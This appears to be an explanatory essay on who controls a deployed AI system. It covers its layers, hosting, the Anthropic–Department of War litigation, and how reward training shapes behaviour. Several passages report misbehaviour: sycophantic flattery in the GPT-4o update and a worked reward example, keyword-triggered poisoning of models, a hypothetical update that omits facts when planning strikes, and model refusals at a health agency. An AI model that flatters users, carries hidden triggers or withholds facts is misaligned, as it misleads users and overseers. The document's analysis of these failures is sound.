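# Who controls a deployed AI system's behaviour: model weights, patches and outside checks

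## What it means to control a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained model in use outside development, together with the instructions, filters and tools around it. Training produces a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights and the code that runs them determine how the model responds. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and decides on new versions. The host runs the model on its own computers, and may be the developer, a cloud company or the customer. Many businesses build products on a model that another company trained, so several organisations may each control a different part of the assistant on a bank's website.

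To say that a company "controls" its AI is to run three questions together:

1. Can the company change the model that is running?
2. Will the change produce the behaviour the company wants?
3. Can anyone else verify either of those things?

Suppose a bank's website has an assistant that answers questions about accounts and fees, using a model the bank rents from a developer. A complaints manager notices that the assistant tells customers overdraft fees are never refundable, although the bank's policy is to refund the first fee in any year. The bank can rewrite the assistant's instructions that afternoon, and the developer can retrain the model, but either change may not work as intended. A new instruction might correct the answer to the plain question but leave the error in place for customers who ask in Polish, or it might lead the assistant to promise refunds the policy does not cover.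 A regulator who is told that the bank has fixed the fault has only the bank's assurance, which may itself depend on the developer's.

The power to change a deployed model depends mostly on where it runs. In *Structured Access* (2022), an early case for offering AI as an online service, Shevlane pointed out that a developer who keeps the model on its own servers can later tighten its protections or withdraw a capability. Developers cannot take back copies they have already handed out.

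That power does not guarantee that a model will behave as the company intends. OpenAI, which trains and hosts its own models, wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect its published account of how they should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe report that six models complied on between 72% and 89% of prompts in the company's own tests, though they caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. A company might also get exactly the behaviour it wants while nobody outside can tell what it did.

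### One request through the bank's assistant

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes a model, which consists of components such as code and weights, from the system around it, which includes the processors and the user interface. The difference matters as soon as a customer types a message such as "You charged me £25 for one day overdrawn. Can I have it back?"

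The bank's software first puts a system prompt, a set of standing text instructions, in front of the user's question. The prompt might set out the refund policy and forbid investment advice. Other instructions may rank above it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes system messages that only OpenAI can write, and it ranks them above business customers' instructions, which rank above those of end users. A few "root" rules rank highest, and no message can override them. The model has to learn this ranking in training, because all the messages reach it as text.

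An input filter then checks the question. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that blocks or flags requests or answers. If it blocks a message, such as one asking for another customer's balance, the main model never runs, so a refusal on the customer's screen may not come from the main model's weights.

If the question passes, the host's computers split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert them to numbers. They then run those numbers through the weights to produce a score for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

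To answer the question about the £25, the model needs the customer's fee history, which is not in its weights, so it generates a request to a tool, a program it can call. The bank's software looks up the account and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. In OpenAI's scheme, a tool's output has no authority by default, so the model should treat a sentence in the account record that looks like an order only as information. The bank also decides which tools exist, and if it doesn't provide one that pays refunds, the assistant cannot send the money even if it promises to.

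Finally, an output filter checks the draft reply and may block it, replace it with a stock message or flag it for staff.

| Part | What it does with the refund question | Who may alter it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets out the refund policy and the assistant's limits | The bank; the developer, for any layer above the bank's |
| Input filter | Blocks or flags the question before the model runs | Whichever of the developer, host and bank operates it |
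| Weights | Turn the assembled text into a reply | The developer; anyone else who holds a copy and can modify it |
| Tools | Fetch the fee history; pay the refund, if the bank permits | The bank, or a supplier whose tool it uses |
| Output filter | Blocks, replaces or flags the reply | Whichever of the developer, host and bank operates it |

This division of labour makes faults hard to locate. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, and that components change one another's effects. They borrow the image of a blended soup, from which nobody can remove the ingredient that tastes wrong. In the bank's case, suppose the host tightens its input filter so that it catches messages containing the words "debt" and "desperate". Customers who send them get a stock reply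 about emotional support. The bank sees the complaints, assumes the model is at fault and rewrites its system prompt. Nothing improves, because the filter stops those messages before they reach the model.

### Why weights are not source code

Suppose the bank had written its refund rule as an ordinary program. Somewhere in the program there would be a line like this:

`if fees_this_year == 1: refund(fee)`

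A programmer can search a bank's code for the word "refund" and find the line that limits refunds to the first fee of the year. To refund the second fee too, she changes the test to `<= 2`. Large programs still surprise the people who maintain them, but the unexpected behaviour can be traced to lines of code that somebody can read.

Shevlane notes that code is both text that people can read and something that works like a machine. He extends the point to weights, which people can inspect and copy as files and also put to practical use. But people learn much less from inspecting weights than from reading code, because a weights file contains numbers.

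A typical unit in a neural network computes something of the form

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights, b is one more learned number and f is a simple fixed function. A single weight says how strongly one input counts in one sum. That sum feeds many others, layer after layer, and a large model has billions of weights. The weights that help produce an answer about overdrafts also help produce answers about recipes and French verbs. No one of them holds the refund rule, and a change to any of them may slightly shift replies on subjects that have nothing to do with banking. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) makes the same point about far smaller trained networks, the kind that steer machines: no one can explain why a single number has its value.

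Researchers have recently tested how illegible weights are. In November 2026, a group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, could identify what small networks did from their raw weights. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, and their results differed between two kinds of network.

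Astra wrote one network itself, weight by weight, to play the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero. The network was in effect a program in another notation and could be read like one. Two AI models, working separately, each translated it into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

Networks from ordinary training were different. Nearly all of their weights are in use, mostly at small values. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and gave Astra the weights. Astra worked out where things were on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games worked. For a Whac-A-Mole network, it located all nine holes and named the game, but it mistook the action that hits a mole for one that the player avoids. The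 equivalent for a bank would be learning that a model has something to do with fees, but not whether it grants refunds.

Other teams got similar results. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), researchers planted a fault in eleven trained networks and found no case where a language model extracted something from the weights that a simple statistic had missed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on small parts of a network but gave no evidence that it could trace what an arbitrary network does. These findings are early. The Turing Institute study was a three-day sprint with few runs per task, and people who can run experiments on a model's internal activity may learn more than someone reading the weights alone. But the networks tested were tiny, and the bank's model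 would be vastly larger.

Developers learn what a model does largely by testing it. For example, they ask a question about refunds in many wordings, languages and contexts and count the wrong answers, though the count covers only the cases they thought to try.

Nobody can read a model's intended behaviour from its weights, so developers write it down separately in a model specification. OpenAI calls its own "an interface, not an implementation", and says that it describes the model and not the entire product. Unlike an edit to source code, which changes the program that runs from it, an edit to a specification doesn't change the weights until the developer trains the model again. A specification also differs from a system prompt. Anthropic used its counterpart, which it calls a constitution, in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put its length at over 35,000 tokens,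 more than ten times that of the published system prompt for the Claude model of the time.

### What a patch is

A patch is any change made after release to correct a behaviour, from an edited prompt to retrained weights. The word comes from ordinary software, where a patch to the refund program would amount to this:

`- if fees_this_year == 1: refund(fee)`
`+ if fees_this_year <= 2: refund(fee)`

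In a software patch, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks the line that replaces it. A reviewer can compare the two and object if the new line is wrong. Customers who buy closed software rarely see these lines, but the supplier's engineers do, and an inspector with the right powers could ask for them.

Anyone with both versions of a model's weights can subtract one file from the other and get an exact list of differences, possibly billions of them. The list proves that the model changed, but it doesn't show how its behaviour changed, for example that the assistant now refunds a second fee or that it has also become ruder.

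Goworek and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one model in each pair to produce gibberish whenever a keyword appeared. Astra then had to identify the poisoned model from the weights alone, without running any code. It was right in 10 runs out of 10 when the poison had been mixed in throughout training. It was right in 7 out of 10 when the poison came from a little extra training at the end, which is also how a developer would usually patch weights. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The extra training had made small changes across all the weights. Astra could rarely tell which version came later, and it never found the keyword in either test.

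A patch to the system prompt is plain text, so a bank that deploys an assistant can show a regulator the exact sentence it added. But neither the bank nor the regulator can work out from that sentence how the assistant will reply, because the sentence takes effect only through the model's weights, so they still have to test the assistant's replies.

### Who can see what

The literature has several names for the bank. OpenAI's specification would call it a "developer" because it builds on OpenAI's service. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives a bank as an example of a professional user. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank would normally be a "deployer", a party that uses an AI system "under its authority", in the wording quoted by *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that it can become a "provider", with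 heavier duties, if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose. "Business customer" is plainer and leaves "developer" free for the organisation that trained the model.

The developer knows the most about the model. It holds the weights, the training records, the results of its internal tests and any instructions it adds above the bank's. It knows much less about the bank's tools and may never learn whether a customer got the £25.

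The host can see which version of the model is running and who has opened or replaced the model's files, even without knowing how the model was trained. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights, limiting access to them by role and monitoring versions, so a careful host would have records of both.

The bank can read its own prompt, its tools' logs and its customers' conversations, but it may know little about the developer's instructions that take priority over its own. According to OpenAI's specification, business customers may not be aware that system messages exist, and may not receive the hidden reasoning that some models generate before they answer. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, while other laboratories keep theirs private. A business that builds on a model depends on the developer's statements about how the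 model itself behaves, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls upstream assurances.

The user sees only the question and the answer. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that users cannot inspect or change the instructions that take priority over their own.

A regulator can question the assistant as any customer can. Any further access depends on what the law entitles it to demand, and from whom. For example, powers over banks do not automatically extend to a company that rents models to them.

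An auditor, a person or firm that checks the system on someone's behalf, sees only what the audited company agrees to show. Kembery and colleagues describe this access in terms of which group may do what to which part of a model. It ranges from sending questions and reading answers (black-box access) to experimenting on the weights (white-box access). An auditor working for the bank could read the prompt, test the filters and ask the refund question in many different ways, but could not examine the weights, because the bank does not have them.

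## Who can change the copy that is running

The bank rents its model directly from the developer. It could instead have rented the same model through a cloud company, installed a copy inside its own network, or downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Answering a customer's question about a £25 fee would involve much the same prompt, filters, weights and tools in every case, but different people could change the answer.

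### Four places to run a model

| Where the model runs | Who can edit the prompt | Who can replace the weights | Who can watch its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's computers | The customer; the developer, for any layer above the customer's | The developer | The developer; the customer, for its own traffic | The developer |
| A cloud company's computers | The customer; the cloud company or developer, for any layer they add | The cloud company, with versions the developer supplies | The cloud company; the customer, for its own traffic; the developer, if the contract gives it access | The cloud company; the developer, if the contract lets it withdraw the model |
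| The customer's closed network | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor, with versions the developer supplies | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor |
| Anywhere, from open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, including with weights they have altered | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A developer that runs its own model can do nearly everything in the table. When its engineers load a new weights file onto the servers, the bank's next customer who asks about overdraft fees gets an answer from the new model. The bank's software still sends its requests to the same address, so the bank may not notice. Some developers offer version pinning, which keeps a customer on one identified version until the customer agrees to change, but the bank still has to trust the developer about which file is on the servers.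 The developer can also cut off a single customer or suspend a model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The bank controls its own prompt and tools, and it can stop sending requests.

When a bank buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company's staff can load, replace or stop the model, but the company's contract with the developer may limit which versions it offers and for how long. If the developer trains a corrected version, the old one keeps answering the bank's customers until someone replaces it. The contract also determines whether the developer sees any of the conversations. Terms vary, so the bank would have to ask both companies who can replace the model and how much notice they must give.

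The developer cannot connect to a model running on a closed network. The bank's staff, or a contractor working for them, load the weights, write the prompt, read the logs and can shut the model down. However, the bank's contract may forbid further training, and the weights may be encrypted so that only certain software can open them. The developer influences the model through what it trained into the weights before delivery and through whatever it offers next.

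With open weights, the bank could also train the model on its own refund decisions, or train away a refusal that annoyed its customers, without asking anyone. The licence might restrict some of this, but the developer would have no technical means of stopping it and would probably never find out.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A copy of a weights file works exactly as well as the original. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with that drive and powerful enough computers can run the model offline indefinitely, because the weights don't expire and the model needs no connection to the developer.

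A developer could supply software that checks for permission every morning and refuses to start without it, as some office programs do. This would work on customers who use the software as supplied. But anyone who holds the unencrypted weights can run them with different software that omits the check, because the model's calculations are ordinary arithmetic. To recall the model, the developer would have to find every copy, get each holder to delete it, and trust their word that they had no others.

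Theft has the same result. The encryption and access limits that RAND recommends make weights harder to steal, but they have no effect on a readable copy that a thief already has. The thief also hasn't accepted a licence and has a strong reason to hide the copy.

A developer that finds a serious fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, which each holder may install or ignore. It can also warn users, ask download sites and cloud companies to stop offering the faulty version, and change the licence for later downloads. It may be able to withdraw rights from people who already have the model, depending on the wording of the original licence, but it would have to identify them and take them to court. These measures work best on organisations with a reputation to protect. A bank would probably install the corrected version, but a fraudster who uses the model to write fake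 bank emails would keep the old one, particularly if the correction made it worse at writing them.

Careful customers, such as banks, are attracted to holding and running their own copy of a model because nobody outside can alter or withdraw it. An army has even more reason to want that assurance, and in 2026 two American courts considered how much of it a military customer had.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

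The parties were Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since a September 2025 executive order. Judge Rita Lin gives the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance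 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Department objected to a supplier setting limits beyond the law. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

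Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

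Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and the Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in California over one statute and in Washington over the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out in the Washington case that the Department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

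The Department also made a complaint involving an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic put press articles in the record identifying the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

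### What Anthropic could reach

Michael set out the Department's case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt the Department had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Both fears would have made sense for a model running on Anthropic's servers, but Claude Gov came through partners' platforms and ran on the Department's systems, so in practice it was close to the closed network in the table.

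The facts that Lin treated as undisputed bear on each kind of control:

- **Changing or stopping the model.** Anthropic's part in deployment is limited to providing the model to the Department or its main contractor. Afterwards it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A deployed model is static and does not degrade or change on its own, which disposes of the drift argument for any copy already installed. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software either. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the Department and cloud providers test that model before anyone uses it in operations.
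- **Seeing how the Department uses it.** Anthropic cannot view the Department's prompts and has no direct visibility into how it uses Claude.
- **Monitoring.** The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version, which records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.
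- **Enforcing the two restrictions.** The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to search through millions of Americans' messages and the model had complied, Anthropic would have received no alert. The company would have had to find out some other way, perhaps from a journalist, and then rely on its contract.

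The version of a model matters, as an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The Department cited the refusals as a reason for distrust, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought they were malicious or even negligent.

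This account of Anthropic's access comes from written declarations by two of its executives, its Chief Science Officer and its Head of Public Sector. Lin did not cite any independent inspection of the Department's systems. The evidence is still considerably stronger than a company's unchecked word, because the Department runs those systems and had a strong incentive to contradict the declarations if it could. It offered no evidence against them, and by the summary judgment stage it had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model in operation.

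Claude Gov might still refuse some of the Department's requests. Lin noted that it keeps some of the commercial version's protections, which include training meant to make the model follow human values and intentions. A model that has learned to refuse a task may refuse it even inside a sealed network where nobody from Anthropic is watching. But Anthropic cannot make the installed copy refuse more or less often, even if it dislikes a particular operation, unless it delivers another model.

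The parties' argument about an "approval role" depends on the same point. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation could well take that as a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage policy. On the undisputed facts, the call would have determined whether the Department was keeping to its contract, but would not have changed what the model did.

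### This copy and the next one

The Department changed its argument during the litigation. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In a later filing the Department wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was not its "true concern". It was worried instead about what it called model poisoning, in which the company might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, regardless of the contract's terms.

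The new argument concerns a different power. The Department controlled the running copy, meaning it could alter, watch or stop the model in use, while Anthropic controlled its successor, meaning it could decide what the next version would be like.

Suppose the Department tests one version of Claude and installs it in January. In June Anthropic offers a new version that translates better and corrects a known fault. In training, by accident or design, the new version has also learned to leave out relevant facts when someone asks it to plan an air strike. The Department's testers try several hundred realistic requests and don't notice. The Department then installs the new version itself, so Anthropic needs no backdoor or remote connection to change how the system behaves.

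The Department can refuse any new version, and it does not dispute that it decides when to install one. But it cannot make the next Claude itself, at least without Anthropic's training methods and staff. If it refuses every update, nobody can tamper with its model from outside, but the model keeps its faults and falls behind newer ones. The Department therefore depends on Anthropic, even though Anthropic cannot change anything the Department is running.

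A bank that uses a model on the developer's servers controls neither the current copy nor its replacement. A bank that runs an open-weights model itself controls its current copy and can train it further to make a modified version, although few banks could train a comparable model from scratch.

Lin rejected the update argument as a justification for the designation. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that the Department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Department tested each Claude model on the kinds of task it planned to use it for, and presented no evidence that those tests would miss a vulnerability. It also did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in its systems had found any wrongdoing. Because the Department chose when to install a new model,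 no emergency excused its acting before Anthropic could respond.

This is persuasive as law, but it leaves the engineering problem open. The Department has not shown that its tests would miss a planted fault, but that does not mean they would catch one. Judges on the appeals court in Washington pressed this point at a hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

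But that worry applies to every model whose weights the Department cannot interpret, including whichever one replaces Claude, so the Department needed another reason to single out Anthropic. It cited trust, saying that Anthropic's refusal of its terms, its questions about military use and its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press had made the company's future models unreliable. Lin answered that asking questions or insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

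### Two statutes, two rulings

Section 3252 of Title 10, the statute in the California case, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts. Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months, so in her view they had nothing to do with sabotage.

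Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and said "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The ruling left the Department free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude.

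The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a wider definition. It applies to "any person" and covers sabotage, malicious functions, the extraction of data, and any act that would "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. In April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. On 25 September, it ruled for the Department by two votes to one.

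Katsas wrote for the majority. The National Law Review, a legal-analysis site, explains that he held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a passage from the opinion stating that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that the company might well have "noble intentions", but wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform functions the Department considered necessary and permitted by contract. RedState adds that he called the manipulation a "certainty", because Anthropic openly says it builds restrictions into Claude.

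By this reasoning, Anthropic's lack of access matters much less, because a developer trains restrictions into a model before delivery and sealing the network afterwards doesn't remove them. The same would apply to each later version for as long as Anthropic keeps training Claude to refuse things.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It disagreed with Lin on free speech, though the events were largely the same, and held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy. It said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions in the California case, because Section 3252 refers to an adversary and the 2018 Act does not.

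Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's summary, she argued that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so courts should read it as covering similar conduct, meaning manipulation that is deliberately subversive or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The National Law Review adds that a company able to cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay could "deny" the government access, and one able to send out updates could "manipulate" its product.

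The majority has a point that a refusal in the middle of an operation does the buyer the same damage whether the developer meant well or badly. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition would cover a large part of the industry and leave the choice of whom to exclude mostly to the Secretary. Henderson's reading keeps the distinction between restrictions the customer knows about and those the customer doesn't. That distinction matters a great deal to anyone who buys a model, because customers can test for a restriction, plan around it or choose another supplier before signing only if they know about it.

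On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument as a warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had not ruled two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in Department work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

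## How a developer sets a model's behaviour, and how often it misses

The D.C. Circuit's majority treated training as the way Anthropic puts the restrictions it wants into Claude. That is roughly right, but training works indirectly. A developer has to turn a rule into examples and scores, adjust billions of weights until the model does better on them, and then find out what else has changed.

### From a written rule to a score

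OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains a model's behaviour. The company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token from a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and becomes more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the high-rated answers more likely and the low-rated ones less likely.

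The ratings combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, agreement with its Model Spec, safety and whether users like the answer. Agreement with the specification is only one of these signals, and someone has to decide how much each one counts.

The score often comes from another trained network, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If they slightly favour answers that compliment them, the reward model will learn that preference too, even if it conflicts with the specification.

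*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective. Training searches for the weights that make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a single number for that answer. E means the average over many prompts and answers.
- π, the policy, is the model in training, regarded as a set of probabilities over possible answers.
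- π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.
- β sets the price of drifting. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on these methods, cites a public training program that fixes it at 0.05.

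Software usually estimates the penalty one token at a time. If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference gave it 5%, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log(0.20/0.05), or about 0.07.

Without the penalty, the model may exploit mistakes in the reward. If its grader gives high scores to long answers full of praise, for example, the model could end up writing little else. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it over-optimisation when a model learns so much from one reward that it gets worse at things outside its training. But the penalty measures only the size of a change, so it penalises a drift towards honesty as much as an equally large drift towards flattery. The developer depends on the reward to tell them apart.

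### How a reward picks the wrong answer

A customer who has paid three overdraft fees this year asks her bank's assistant whether she is managing her money well. The assistant could answer honestly that her rent leaves the account two days before her salary arrives and suggest moving the payment, or it could flatter her by saying she is doing brilliantly and has been unlucky.

Say the honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developer adds the scores together, counting quality in full and multiplying approval by a weight w:

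honest: 0.8 + 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer gets the higher reward when 0.6w is more than 0.2, or w is above one third. A developer who believes quality matters twice as much as approval, and so sets w at 0.5, will still reward flattery.

How much the model changes also depends on β and on the reference model. If training maximises the objective exactly, the probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose these are the only two possible answers, and the reference model flatters 10% of the time.

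| Approval weight w | Reward, honest | Reward, flattering | Flattery after training, β = 0.05 | Flattery after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2% | 9% |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 45% | 12% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 99.7% | 20% |

A high β limits both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit of a good one. When w is 0.2, the reward favours honesty, but training with a high β barely reduces the model's initial flattery.

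The developer in this example controls every number except the most important ones, the answer's actual honesty and usefulness, for which it has only proxy scores. A harmless-looking change in weighting can push a model across the threshold, and something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this behaviour.

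The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI had tested each change individually, and each had looked like an improvement. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the button data probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In some cases, the model's memory of a user added to the sycophancy. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

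OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish how heavily it weighted each signal, or results from retraining the model without the button data, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

The update had passed the company's usual checks:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
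- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good numbers and released it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on those same ratings. In the example of the overdrawn customer, the flattering version would win such a test by 0.9 to 0.3.

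By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been fully in use for about three days before the rollback began. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the A/B test results are good.

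### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more trivial fault that lasted much longer. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which caused little alarm. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentions of these creatures became much more common, usually in metaphors.

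ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of which was "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

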